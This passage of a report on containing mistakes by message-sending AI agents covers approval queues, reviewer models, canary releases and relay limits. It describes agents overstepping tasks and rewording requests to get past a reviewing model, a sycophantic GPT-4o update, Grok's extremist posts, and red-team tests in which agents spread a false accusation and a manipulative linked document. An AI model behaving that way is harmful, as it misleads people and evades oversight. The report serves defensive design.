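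This is good evidence that frequent prompts drive people to remove the control. It is weaker evidence about attention, because Trębacz and colleagues did not test whether people who kept the prompts read them. The users were also software developers at an AI company, and the requests were about computer commands. Someone in customer support may find a bad email much easier to recognize than a bad command.

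The support company can measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding a few deliberately faulty drafts to the approval queue each week, such as one with another customer's address in it, and counting how many they refuse. The gateway must block the planted drafts whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers approve half of them, either they are getting too many requests or the approval screen hides the problem.

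Before running any test, a team can estimate how much work it would take to review every message. The support agent sent 320 messages on its busiest day. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take two hours and 40 minutes, and if one in a hundred were bad, the reviewer would find about three. A reviewer would probably read the last hundred messages less carefully than the first hundred.

### Ways to ask less often

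An agent can write drafts and leave the sending to its user. Farlow still uses AI to draft emails, but now rereads them before they go out. This method suits a person who sends a few dozen emails a day. For a support desk, it means approving every message, with all the fatigue that causes. It also protects recipients only if the agent's account access excludes sending, since an agent told only to write drafts might still send them.

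Batch approval works better for similar messages. One staff member could approve all 60 payment reminders together each morning after seeing the number of recipients, the full list and a few of the emails. This would require 20 approvals over four weeks instead of well over a thousand.

How many emails the person should read depends on the kind of fault. If all 60 have the same mistake, reading one is enough. If only three are bad, a random sample of five will include at least one of them about 23% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 71% of the time. An agent that words every email afresh is more likely to produce scattered mistakes. The company can avoid many of them by using the same text in every email and letting the agent fill in only the name, amount and date. The approver can then read the text once and sort the amounts to look for unusual ones.

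A second model can review every message without tiring. In Codex, a reviewing model called Auto-review cut the number of stops for human approval by a factor of about 200. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on artificial cases because dangerous actions were rare in real use. It refused 90.3% of cases where an agent had overstepped its task, for example by transferring data the user had not meant to share. It refused 99.3% of cases where hostile text had led the agent to run outside code, expose secrets or upload files.

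The agents in this report's examples mostly overstepped without any attacker, so the lower figure applies. At that rate, about one overreaching action in ten would get through. The average may be misleading for a repeated fault. If an agent puts the same plausible mistake in 50 emails, a reviewer that misses it once may well miss it every time.

A separate model has a clear advantage over an agent checking itself, because it only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. The agent also has a task to finish, and Trębacz and colleagues note that this pushes it to treat the approval boundary as an obstacle. When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives a reason, and in more than half of cases Codex then found an acceptable way to continue. After repeated refusals, the system stops the agent so it can't keep rewording a request until one version passes.

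The researchers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee. An agent hiding its intentions could also write an innocent-looking request. A company should therefore keep the fixed rules on recipients and totals, and use the second model for what those rules can't cover, such as whether a message reveals too much.

The reviewer also needs access to the company's policies and the agent's recent messages. Without them, it can't recognize a wrong refund deadline or tell that an email is the fourth in a row. For the support agent, a sensible arrangement is for the second model to read every message and pass doubtful ones to a person, with human approval always required for public posts and anything sent to more than 20 people.

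### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-known example of what can happen when an organization removes human review to save money. It used ordinary automation rather than an AI agent. The government began using it in 2015 to find welfare recipients it had overpaid, and a royal commission reported on the scheme's failure in 2023.

Previously, when tax records suggested that someone had earned more than they declared, a compliance officer looked into it and could ask the employer for pay records. Officers started about 20,000 such cases a year. Under the new scheme, computers did most of this work and sent the letters, and recipients had to prove that the government was wrong. By late 2016, the computers were sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times the earlier rate.

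The calculation was faulty because welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly totals, which the system often divided by 26. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would spread the $13,000 over the whole year and calculate that the person had earned $500 a fortnight while on benefits, when the real figure was zero. An officer with the pay records would have seen the error at once.

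In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The error lasted so long because officials did not act on the complaints. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the debts were wrong. From March 2017 an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal those decisions, but kept using averages for everyone else until November 2019. Early letters also left out the compliance team's phone number, which made mistakes harder to report.

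Requiring an officer's signature on each letter, as before, would not have been enough to fix Robodebt. An officer who saw only the averaged income and the resulting debt would have found that the sums agreed, and with 20,000 letters a week would have had little time to look further. The earlier reviews worked because officers could check the claim against separate evidence and had few enough cases to do so. A person approving the support agent's messages needs the same two things. Before approving 60 payment reminders, for example, the approver should be able to check the billing records to see whether the customers owe the money.

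## Releasing messages and changes to a few people first

An approver with all the right records can still miss a fault that appears only after a message is sent. A canary release, which goes to a few people first, limits the harm from such a fault. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that the name comes from the birds miners took underground because dangerous gases affected them sooner than people.

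A company can use a canary release in two ways. It can send the messages in a large batch to a random sample of recipients before sending the rest, or it can use a new model, prompt or tool for a small share of the agent's work before fully replacing the old version.

### Sending a batch to a sample

Suppose the support agent has drafted an email to each of the 40,000 customers about a new refund policy, and has worded each one slightly differently. The company could release them like this:

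1. The gateway freezes the drafts and the recipient list, so that nothing changes between the sample and the rest.
2. It picks 150 customers at random and sends only their emails. The agent has no way to release the others.
3. A staff member reads those 150 emails as the mail server sent them, and follows the links.
4. The company waits for replies and bounces, and compares them with those from an earlier mailing of the same kind.
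5. If all is well, a person approves a second stage of 3,000 emails, and later the remainder. If not, the gateway discards the unsent drafts and the company writes to whoever got a bad one.

The sample has to be random because lists usually have an order. The first 150 rows might all be customers who joined in the company's first year, before it sold anything abroad. But even a random sample can miss a small group. If 2% of customers get their email in Spanish, a sample of 150 will include about three of them, so drawing an extra 30 customers from each less common language is worthwhile.

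Staff should also read some of the drafts before any are sent, since that puts nobody at risk. Sending a small sample can then reveal problems that don't show up in the drafts. For example, the Los Angeles evacuation alert lost its target area after officials had finished drafting it. A mail program can pair the wrong name with an address, and a link may work only inside the company's own network. Customers may misread a sentence that every employee understands.

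### How large the sample must be

If a fault affects a share p of the messages, a message picked at random is fine with probability 1 − p. The probability that n such messages are all fine is (1 − p)^n, so at least one bad message turns up with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. To make that at least 95%, n must be at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a fault affecting 2% of messages, this gives 148.3, so the company needs 149. When p is small, 3/p is a good approximation.

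The formula assumes that someone reads every message and recognizes the fault. If the company waits for complaints instead, p is the share of recipients who get a bad message and complain. If one affected person in 20 complains, a 2% fault draws complaints from only 0.1% of recipients, and the sample must be about 3,000.

| Share of messages with the fault | Messages to read | Recipients needed if 1 in 20 complains |
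|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 59 |
| 10% | 29 | 598 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,914, more than the whole list |

Reading the emails is better. Reading 149 of them at 30 seconds each takes an hour and a quarter. About three customers will have received a bad email after 149 are sent, compared with about 60 after 3,000.

Complaints are even less useful if the company only counts them, because some customers complain about any mailing. Suppose four people in every thousand usually do. In a sample of 1,000, the 2% fault would affect 20 people and add one complaint, and a total of five would not stand out from normal variation. A count can still catch a fault that causes many more complaints. Ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so ten is a sensible point at which to withdraw the batch. But one complaint should be enough if the customer has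 received somebody else's bank details.

Human readers miss things too. A reader who catches nine faults in ten would need to read 165 emails instead of 149, which is only a little more work. But a larger sample doesn't help with a mistake the reader can't recognize, such as a wrong deadline.

A sample with no faults can also miss a problem that affects hundreds of people. After 149 good emails, the company can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 2%, but 2% of 40,000 is 800 people. The procedure therefore has a second stage. If 3,000 emails are all good, the rate is probably below 0.1%, or 40 people. One person would need 25 hours to read them, so the company would have to use its reviewing model to check most of them.

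### How long to wait

Staff can start reading the sampled messages as soon as they are sent, but replies take time, and widening the release too early has the same effect as using a smaller sample. If a company widens the release after four hours and only half of all complaints have arrived by then, the visible rate of the 2% fault falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the sample would have to double to about 6,000 to compensate.

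The company can set the wait from its own records, for instance by checking how long earlier mailings took to draw 90% of their replies. The wait will also depend on the day, since a sample sent at six on a Friday evening may produce nothing useful until Monday.

For a new version of the agent, the wait also depends on how long its tasks last. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. If refund queries often take ten days to resolve, a one-day trial can't show whether the new version resolves them correctly. The measurements should also cover only the trial period. In Google's example, a team runs a 30-minute canary but judges it by errors per hour, so it blames the new version for errors that happened before the trial started.

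Published rules of thumb call for a fairly short first stage. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* suggests holding it for a few hours to a day, which is long enough to notice a problem such as a fivefold rise in crashes, then widening the release to 10%, 50% and everyone. For changes to a model's prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours.

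### Trying a new version on part of the work

Those rules suit services with heavy traffic. The support agent gets about 100 queries a day, so 10% of its traffic for two days is 20 queries. A fault that affects 2% of queries has only a 33% chance of appearing among them. Reaching 149 queries would take 15 days at that share, or three days if the new version handled half the work, which would expose far more customers. The system in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) gives new versions just 1–5% of traffic, which is still a lot of conversations in a service that size.

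A small company can get most of its test sample from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on such conversations without exposing any users to it. The researchers removed identifying details from real conversations, cut each one off at a certain point and had the new model write the next response. They then looked for new kinds of misbehavior and estimated how often each would occur, and they could check those estimates against what happened after release. The support company has 2,800 logged queries, more than enough to find a fault that occurs 2% of the time.

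The gateway has to intercept every tool call during such a replay. Google warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system could charge real customers, and a replayed support query could similarly send a real email. Replay also stops at the new response, so it can't show how a customer would have reacted or how the conversation would have continued.

A live trial therefore still has a place after the replay. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that the team behind a large conversational assistant used both. It ran the new system on real requests while the old one answered users, then gave it a little live traffic with an immediate fallback, and then expanded by region and language. For the support agent, the live part could work as follows:

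1. Freeze the new version. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a version can include the prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as the software.
2. Decide which result will end the trial and who has the authority to end it. A circuit breaker can apply some of these rules automatically.
3. Assign customers at random to the new version or the old one, and keep each customer with the same version throughout. Otherwise an odd reply from the new version could change the customer's next message, which the old version would then have to answer.
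4. Run both versions at once. Comparing this week with last week would mix up the effect of the change with the effect of a holiday or a price rise.
5. Measure the two groups separately. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of its requests and gets 5% of the traffic raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point.
6. Give the new version more customers, or restore the old one and repair what the new one did.

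The version also has to stay unchanged during the trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent shouldn't be able to change itself during a canary, because the company would then be watching a different version from the one it tested. Many agents keep notes for their own later use, and a note such as "customers like it when I waive the fee" can change an agent's behavior as much as a new prompt can. The safest course is to make those notes read-only until the trial ends.

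A trial this small can reveal only large faults. If the old version resolves 80% of queries and the new one 77%, the company would need about 2,900 queries in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. At 100 queries a day, that would take 58 days. Replaying old queries is the only practical way for the company to notice such a decline.

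Most evidence that canary releases work comes from ordinary software. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze, the navigation app, estimates these releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. However, Davidovich worked at Waze and Chamley at Google Cloud, which promotes the tool involved. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have barely studied how canary releases work for AI models in changing conditions.

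### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release started. GPT-4o was answering people in a chat, not sending messages as an agent, but the same kind of test could mislead a company that runs an agent.

The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

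The new version generally did well in tests on stored questions, and the small group of users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of them had named sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and released the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

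OpenAI judged the trial by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that flatters people can do well on all of those, so a larger sample would not have helped. Ratings had also helped shape the update, so the trial was partly measuring the same thing that had gone wrong. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored the update for two days, when it was already live on a service with 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 10% of users for those two days of monitoring,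 the other 90% might never have seen the update.

The support company could make the same mistake. If a new version of its agent promises refunds that customers aren't owed, satisfaction will rise throughout the trial, and the trouble will begin when the refunds don't arrive, so someone has to compare the agent's promises with the refund policy.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also planned an optional early phase for users who want to give feedback, although these volunteers may differ from other users.

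### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, an AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, in some cases without prompting.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok's account on X, and the update added a set of outdated instructions. The company traced the behavior to three of these instructions by removing parts of the text and testing again. They told Grok to reply "just like a human", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said this led Grok to echo extremist posts by other users.

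The update was live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon. xAI noticed the posts that morning, so about three hours or more passed before it switched off Grok's replies. xAI's explanation doesn't mention testing the update on a share of the replies first. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement posted on Grok's account at the time, which thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping to identify problems quickly. This suggests that the public did at least part of the checking.

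xAI's account may not cover everything. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend the company had already changed Grok's published instructions so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". How much that earlier change contributed is unclear.

Staging would have been harder for Grok than for an email agent. xAI could have sent 1% of requests through the new code, but even a few public replies can reach a huge audience. Replay would have suited Grok better, because xAI could have run the new code on the previous day's requests and read the replies before publishing any. If one reply in 50 was offensive, reading 149 replies would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one offensive reply.

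A staged release also has to be impossible to skip. Gold recalls in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that in May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and that xAI blamed a "rogue employee" for the change. If one employee can change what a public account posts to everyone, a staged release can catch only the errors of employees who choose to follow the procedure.

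### Cloudflare's staged change with an unstaged result

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. On November 18, 2025, much of that traffic failed for about three hours. The failure involved ordinary automation rather than an agent making decisions, and it happened even though engineers were gradually releasing the change that led to it.

Cloudflare was updating permissions in a database, one part at a time. Every five minutes, a query on that database produced a file that helped the company recognize automated visitors, and Cloudflare sent each new file to all its machines at once. Cloudflare (2025) explained that day that the query returned duplicate rows on the updated parts of the database. This made the file too large for the traffic software, which crashed. A change to only part of one database could therefore bring down the whole network.

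The gradual update also made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack. An automated test had detected trouble at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, but Cloudflare did not stop sending out new files until 14:24. It had a good file in place six minutes later.

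An agent can cause the same problem through shared data. Suppose the new version of the support agent handles 5% of queries but can edit the help articles that the old version also reads. If it puts the wrong refund deadline in an article, every customer may get that deadline, and comparing the two groups will show no difference. During a trial, the new version needs its own copy of anything it can edit.

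Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traced this outage and another on December 5 to changes in settings, which reached the entire network within seconds. The company already released software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic and moving on to growing percentages of customers, and it reversed a release automatically if something went wrong. It decided to stage settings in the same way, and in the spring of 2026 it announced that it had finished. The company expects that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. Its software should also reject a file it can't read and continue with the previous one.

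xAI and Cloudflare each changed something outside the main software that probably looked too minor for a full release. Changes to an agent that may seem just as minor, such as a new sentence in the prompt, a longer contact list or a looser approval rule, need a staged release because each can alter every message the agent sends.

### What a small sample misses

Rare faults usually go unnoticed in a canary release. If one message in 10,000 were faulty, about four of the 40,000 customers would be affected, and the company would have to read almost 30,000 messages to be 95% sure of finding a faulty one.

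In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from far fewer queries. A model may answer the same query well 999 times and badly once, so they measured how likely each query was to produce a bad answer instead of checking a single answer. They then used how steeply the risk rose among the ten riskiest queries to project the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their tests on misuse.

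Those tests covered attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from a model, so they are only indirect evidence about customer emails. A factor of ten is also a wide margin. The support company could still use the forecast to judge whether a fault it has never seen is worth looking for. To make the forecast, it would only have to replay each logged query many times.

The people who try a new version first may also differ from those who use it later. In 2026 three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that some staff were using a different build from the public one. One of the changes was a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions left idle for over an hour. It got through code reviews, automated tests and use by staff, and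 the company took more than a week to find the cause.

Another change was an instruction to keep answers short, which passed several weeks of internal testing before broader tests found a 3% drop in performance. The three changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like normal variation at first. Google recommends running one canary at a time partly to avoid such confusion. Anthropic has promised more gradual releases and plans to have more of its staff use the public build.

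Some messages are too urgent to send to a few people first. A warning about stolen passwords loses value by the hour, and an evacuation alert by the minute. But urgency often leads people to skip checks that would have taken very little time. Cloudflare's December outage began with a rushed change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, and the company later concluded that near-instant changes were "rarely necessary". Five people could read 150 emails in 15 minutes, which is an acceptable delay for the password warning. An evacuation alert has to be tested beforehand, with a fixed template and regular trial runs to staff phones.

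Finally, the people in the sample bear the risk for everyone else. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes that restoring the old version doesn't reverse what the new one did in the outside world. A canary is suitable when the company could fix any mistake with an apology and a corrected email. When one bad message could reveal a medical condition or empty a bank account, the company should rely on replay and test accounts until it has good reason to expect no such message.

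Cloudflare now starts some changes with its free customers. That makes commercial sense, but the same people always encounter faults first, and they may use the service differently from paying customers. The support company can spread the risk by drawing a new random sample each time and excluding anyone already picked. With one mailing a week and a sample of 150, no customer would be picked twice in five years.

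## Keeping recipients from spreading the error

Rate limits, budgets and canary releases restrict how many people get a faulty message from the agent itself. Some recipients will then pass it on. A customer may forward a mistaken discount code to friends, an employee may complain to the whole company by replying to all, or another company's agent may repeat a false statement it has read. This spread, called relay, can continue long after someone switches off the agent that made the mistake.

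### How far a message travels

Suppose each recipient has a probability q of passing a message on, and anyone who does sends it to k others. On average, each recipient then leads to R = kq new ones. Those R people lead to R² more, and so on. Counting the first recipient, the total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This holds only if R is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a message that catches on can keep spreading until there are no new people to reach.

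If 4% of recipients forward a message to 20 people each, R, the average number of new recipients per recipient, is 0.8, and the message reaches five people for each first recipient, including that recipient. If nobody can forward it to more than five others, R falls to 0.2 and the total to 1.25. With its token bucket, the support agent in the running example could reach 55 customers before anyone stopped it. Forwarding would raise that to 275 people without the forwarding limit and about 69 with it.

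| Share of recipients who forward | Total per first recipient, 20 forwards each | Total per first recipient, 5 forwards each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 4% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 5% | No limit | 1.3 |

The total rises steeply as R approaches 1, so a slightly more interesting message can reach many more people. A discount code is more tempting to forward than a payment reminder, so a company that estimates q from ordinary mail will underestimate it for the code.

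Outcomes also vary widely around the average. If each person who forwards the error sends it to 20 people and q is 4%, 96 of every 100 first recipients tell nobody, and the other four start chains that average 101 people.

The formula assumes that every copy reaches someone new, that people act independently, and that interest doesn't fade. It often overestimates the number of people reached, because friends have contacts in common and people lose interest in old news. The figure for the cap also assumes that nobody gets around the cap by forwarding the message four times, to five people each time.

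### Reply-all storms

For a large mailing list, k is the number of people on it. If a message goes to 13,000 people who can all reply to everyone, R is below 1 only if each message draws, on average, less than one reply-all. Each message reaches the same people, so the formula counts copies of messages, not new recipients.

Larry Osterman's *Me Too!* (Microsoft, 2004) describes a 1997 incident at Microsoft in which recipients spread an error, though it involved people and ordinary mail software, not an AI agent. A developer had created several mailing lists, each containing about a quarter of the company's mailboxes. An employee noticed being on one of them, called Bedlam DL3, and wrote to the whole list asking to be removed. Others replied to everyone with "Me too!", and some replied to everyone telling people to stop doing so.

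Osterman estimates that the system carried about 15.6 million messages in roughly an hour. He assumed that 1,000 people each replied to 13,000 mailboxes, which makes 13 million messages, and that 200 of them had asked for receipts, which adds 2.6 million. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, and in one place he gives the size of the list as 25,000 instead of 13,000.

A software bug made the storm worse. A mail server crashed whenever it handled a message with more than 8,000 recipients, but only after delivering the first 8,000 copies. When it restarted, it sent the message to the same 8,000 people and crashed again. Staff needed about two days to restore the system. Microsoft then limited the number of recipients per message in its mail software.

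A storm can also start without anyone replying. In 2006 a permissions error let all 2,500 members of another Microsoft list send mail in the list's name, according to Microsoft's *It’s Bedlam all over again…* (2006). Someone did so, realized the mistake and tried to recall the message. Each recipient's mail program then automatically reported whether the recall had worked, and because the list was the sender, the reports went to the list. If all 2,500 reports went to all 2,500 members, the recall produced 6.25 million messages.

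The largest of these storms hit England's National Health Service on November 14, 2016. An IT consultant emailed what she thought was a group of fewer than 20 people, but a configuration error sent her message to about 840,000 accounts, according to Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017), which drew on an official report. The system carried 500 million emails in 75 minutes, compared with three to five million on a normal day.

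About 595 messages to the full list of 840,000 people would account for all 500 million deliveries, so fewer than one recipient in 1,400 had to reply. Asking staff to be more careful would not have helped much, because they could not see the error and thought they were answering a small group.

The service's designers had required a limit on how many emails a user could send at once, but the contractor, Accenture, had not yet delivered it. Staff stopped the storm by turning off reply-all across the service and deleting the list.

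### Microsoft's automatic block

In May 2020 Microsoft released a control for reply-all storms to its business email customers. Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection in Exchange Online* (2020) describes the original rule, which blocked further replies to all for four hours if a thread drew ten replies to more than 5,000 recipients within 60 minutes. Anyone who tried to reply to all during the block got the message back with an explanation.

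A year later Microsoft lowered the default threshold to 2,500 recipients and lengthened the block to six hours, according to its *Reply All Storm Protection Customizable Settings* (2021). Administrators can now set the threshold at 1,000 to 5,000 recipients and 2 to 20 replies, and the block at 1 to 24 hours. When the settings were first introduced, the minimum was five replies and the longest block was 12 hours, according to the IT site Petri.

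On the Bedlam list, the rule would have let through the original message and ten replies, or 143,000 copies instead of 13 million. On the NHS list, eleven messages would still have made 9.2 million copies, about two or three days' worth of normal mail. A list that large needs a limit on who can write to it.

One customer asked Microsoft to allow a threshold as low as 250 recipients for its reply-all storm protection. According to a company comment under *New Reply-all Storm Protection Report, Settings UI, and Alert Policy* (2022), Microsoft declined because most legitimate conversations take place on lists of 500 or fewer, and false alarms would lead customers to turn the feature off. A storm on a list of 900 people therefore gets no protection, and neither does a slow one that draws nine replies an hour.

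Microsoft told another customer that the feature counts replies and recipients and does not examine the text. That makes it a good model for controlling agents, because they can word every reply differently. Microsoft reported that the first version had reduced the effect of storms inside the company, but gave no figures.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp has tried to reduce k for people by limiting how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. It began testing a limit in July 2018, with a stricter limit of five chats in India. In January 2019 it applied the limit of five worldwide, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). Since April 2020, users have been able to forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has already been forwarded many times.

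WhatsApp credited its earlier limits with a 25% fall in total forwards. Within about two weeks of the 2020 change, it issued a statement, quoted by Innovation Village, that "highly forwarded" messages (those forwarded more than five times) had fallen by 70%. Both figures come from the company and count forwards, not the people who saw the messages. The second also covers a few unusual weeks early in the pandemic, when forwarding had just risen sharply.

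A limit of five chats still lets one person forward a message to many people, because a chat can be a group. In 2019 a group could have 256 members, so five groups could contain 1,275 people besides the sender. R would then be below 1 only if fewer than one recipient in 1,275 passed the message on.

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) tested the forwarding limits in a simulation. The researchers collected images from public political groups around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and 362,739 users, and the data for the other two countries covered a few hundred groups each. They then linked groups that shared a member and simulated a message spreading through the network.

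Their model borrows from epidemiology and puts each user in one of three states: susceptible (has not seen the message), exposed (has received it but not shared it) and infected (has shared it). It works as follows:

1. One random user starts out infected.
2. An infected user sends the message to some of his or her groups, up to the forwarding limit.
3. Every member of those groups becomes exposed.
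4. Each exposed user has a fixed chance of becoming infected and sharing the message in turn.
5. The process repeats until the message stops spreading or everyone has shared it.

The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. Lower limits slowed the spread by a factor of about ten, and by up to a hundred compared with 256 groups. But a highly viral message could still reach the entire network within 60 rounds, whatever the limit.

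The basic version of the model makes that result likely because nobody loses interest, so a message on a connected network will usually reach everyone eventually. Melo and colleagues therefore also gave messages a limited lifetime. With a limit of five groups, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 was shared by almost all of them.

Delay can still help if someone uses the time to stop the message. At around 50 rounds, many users had seen the message but few had shared it, so disabling forwarding for that message could have contained it. In a version that used the real timing of posts, 60% of users in India saw the message within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five, so a company that needed a night to notice its mistake would be much too late. In Indonesia, the message took more than two weeks to infect 80% of users.

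The study covers only public political groups, where strangers mix and misinformation is common, so private family chats may behave differently. There is little later evidence on whether the limits work. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) reconstructed chains of messages and found that messages forwarded at least five times spread about 21% more broadly and about 6% deeper than messages never forwarded. This suggests that a forwarding count is a useful warning sign, but the paper did not compare spread with and without a limit.

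### Automatic replies that answer each other

Software can relay messages much faster than people can. If two people both turn on automatic replies and one writes to the other, the two programs may answer each other indefinitely, because k and q are both 1 and so R is 1. If each reply goes to several addresses that also answer automatically, the number of messages multiplies, which programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode".

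Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, set out rules to prevent such loops. Engineers know the document as RFC 3834. Its main rules for programs that answer email are:

- Add a hidden label, the Auto-Submitted header, to every automatic message. The value is "auto-replied" for an answer and "auto-generated" for a message the program starts itself, such as a scheduled reminder.
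- Don't answer a message that has this label, unless its value is "no".
- Don't send the same person the same absence notice more than once in several days. Seven days is the recommended default.
- Send each automatic reply to only one recipient.
- Send the reply from an empty return address, or from one that never answers automatically. Never reply to an empty return address.
- Don't include much of the original message in the reply, because someone could use the program to pass on spam or abuse.

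The label brings q to zero when both programs follow the rules, and the other rules limit the damage when one doesn't. Sending to a single recipient keeps k at 1, and the seven-day rule ends a loop of identical notices after one reply. The seven-day rule would also have spared the Boxmining writer's girlfriend the repeated pairing requests that were triggered automatically every time she messaged him.

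Moore also explains why automatic replies should not go to the Reply-To address. A person may have set it to an entire mailing list, assuming that another person would read the message and think before answering. A program has no information about who is on the list or why.

RFC 3834 covers only email, not instant messages or texts. It also depends on automatic messages being labeled correctly. If an AI assistant writes from its owner's ordinary account, the message may have no label and look like one a person typed. An AI agent can accidentally get around the seven-day rule against repeating a reply, because it rarely writes the same reply twice.

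### Loops and false accusations among agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw AI agents. The agents had their own email accounts and access to Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers lifted OpenClaw's default restrictions on tools and ignored its advice against letting untrusted people write to an agent. They were looking for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures happen.

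The researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it got stuck in a loop, answering emails it had already answered. They stopped the loop by limiting the agent to unread messages.

The researchers then tried to cause loops on purpose. In one attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code for comparison. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. In another attempt, a researcher told Flux and an agent called Ash to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The two agents designed a coordination system that nobody had requested.

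The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that that exchange lasted at least nine days and ran to about 60,000 tokens, but the current version puts it at about an hour, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. Either way, the instruction had no stopping point. Even at one message a minute from each agent, an hour would produce 120 messages. A cap of eight replies per thread would have ended the exchange within minutes.

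Ash also spread a false accusation. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and claimed that a named person was trying to harm him and all Jews. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to post about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash complied and, according to the study's log, contacted at least 52 agents. Ash itself couldn't post on Moltbook because of an unrelated suspension.

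Within minutes, several people asked the researcher about the message, which is what a company would want recipients to do. Shapira and colleagues do not describe any of them spreading the claim further. The case is therefore stronger evidence that an agent will broadcast a false accusation on request than that such an accusation will spread from agent to agent.

Another case is closer to the chain that Scott Shambaugh feared. Ash wiped its own email setup at a researcher's request, to protect a fictional password she had shared with it, and then wrote about this on Moltbook. An agent outside the study put Ash on a public "arrests" list for credential theft. The outside agent had apparently turned a true but confusing story into a false charge without anyone in the study asking it to.

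Ash also shared a harmful document without prompting. A researcher had persuaded it to follow a "constitution" that he could edit online, and then added instructions for Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link. Sharing a link can be worse than sharing text, because the author can change the linked document after the recipient has decided to trust it.

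The agents refused to relay some messages. One researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a fake system update containing hidden instructions for any agent that read it. The agent decoded the instructions and refused, and it refused again when he put similar ones in an image. The same study also includes failures, so a company can't count on the model to recognize what it shouldn't pass on.

### Rules for the gateway

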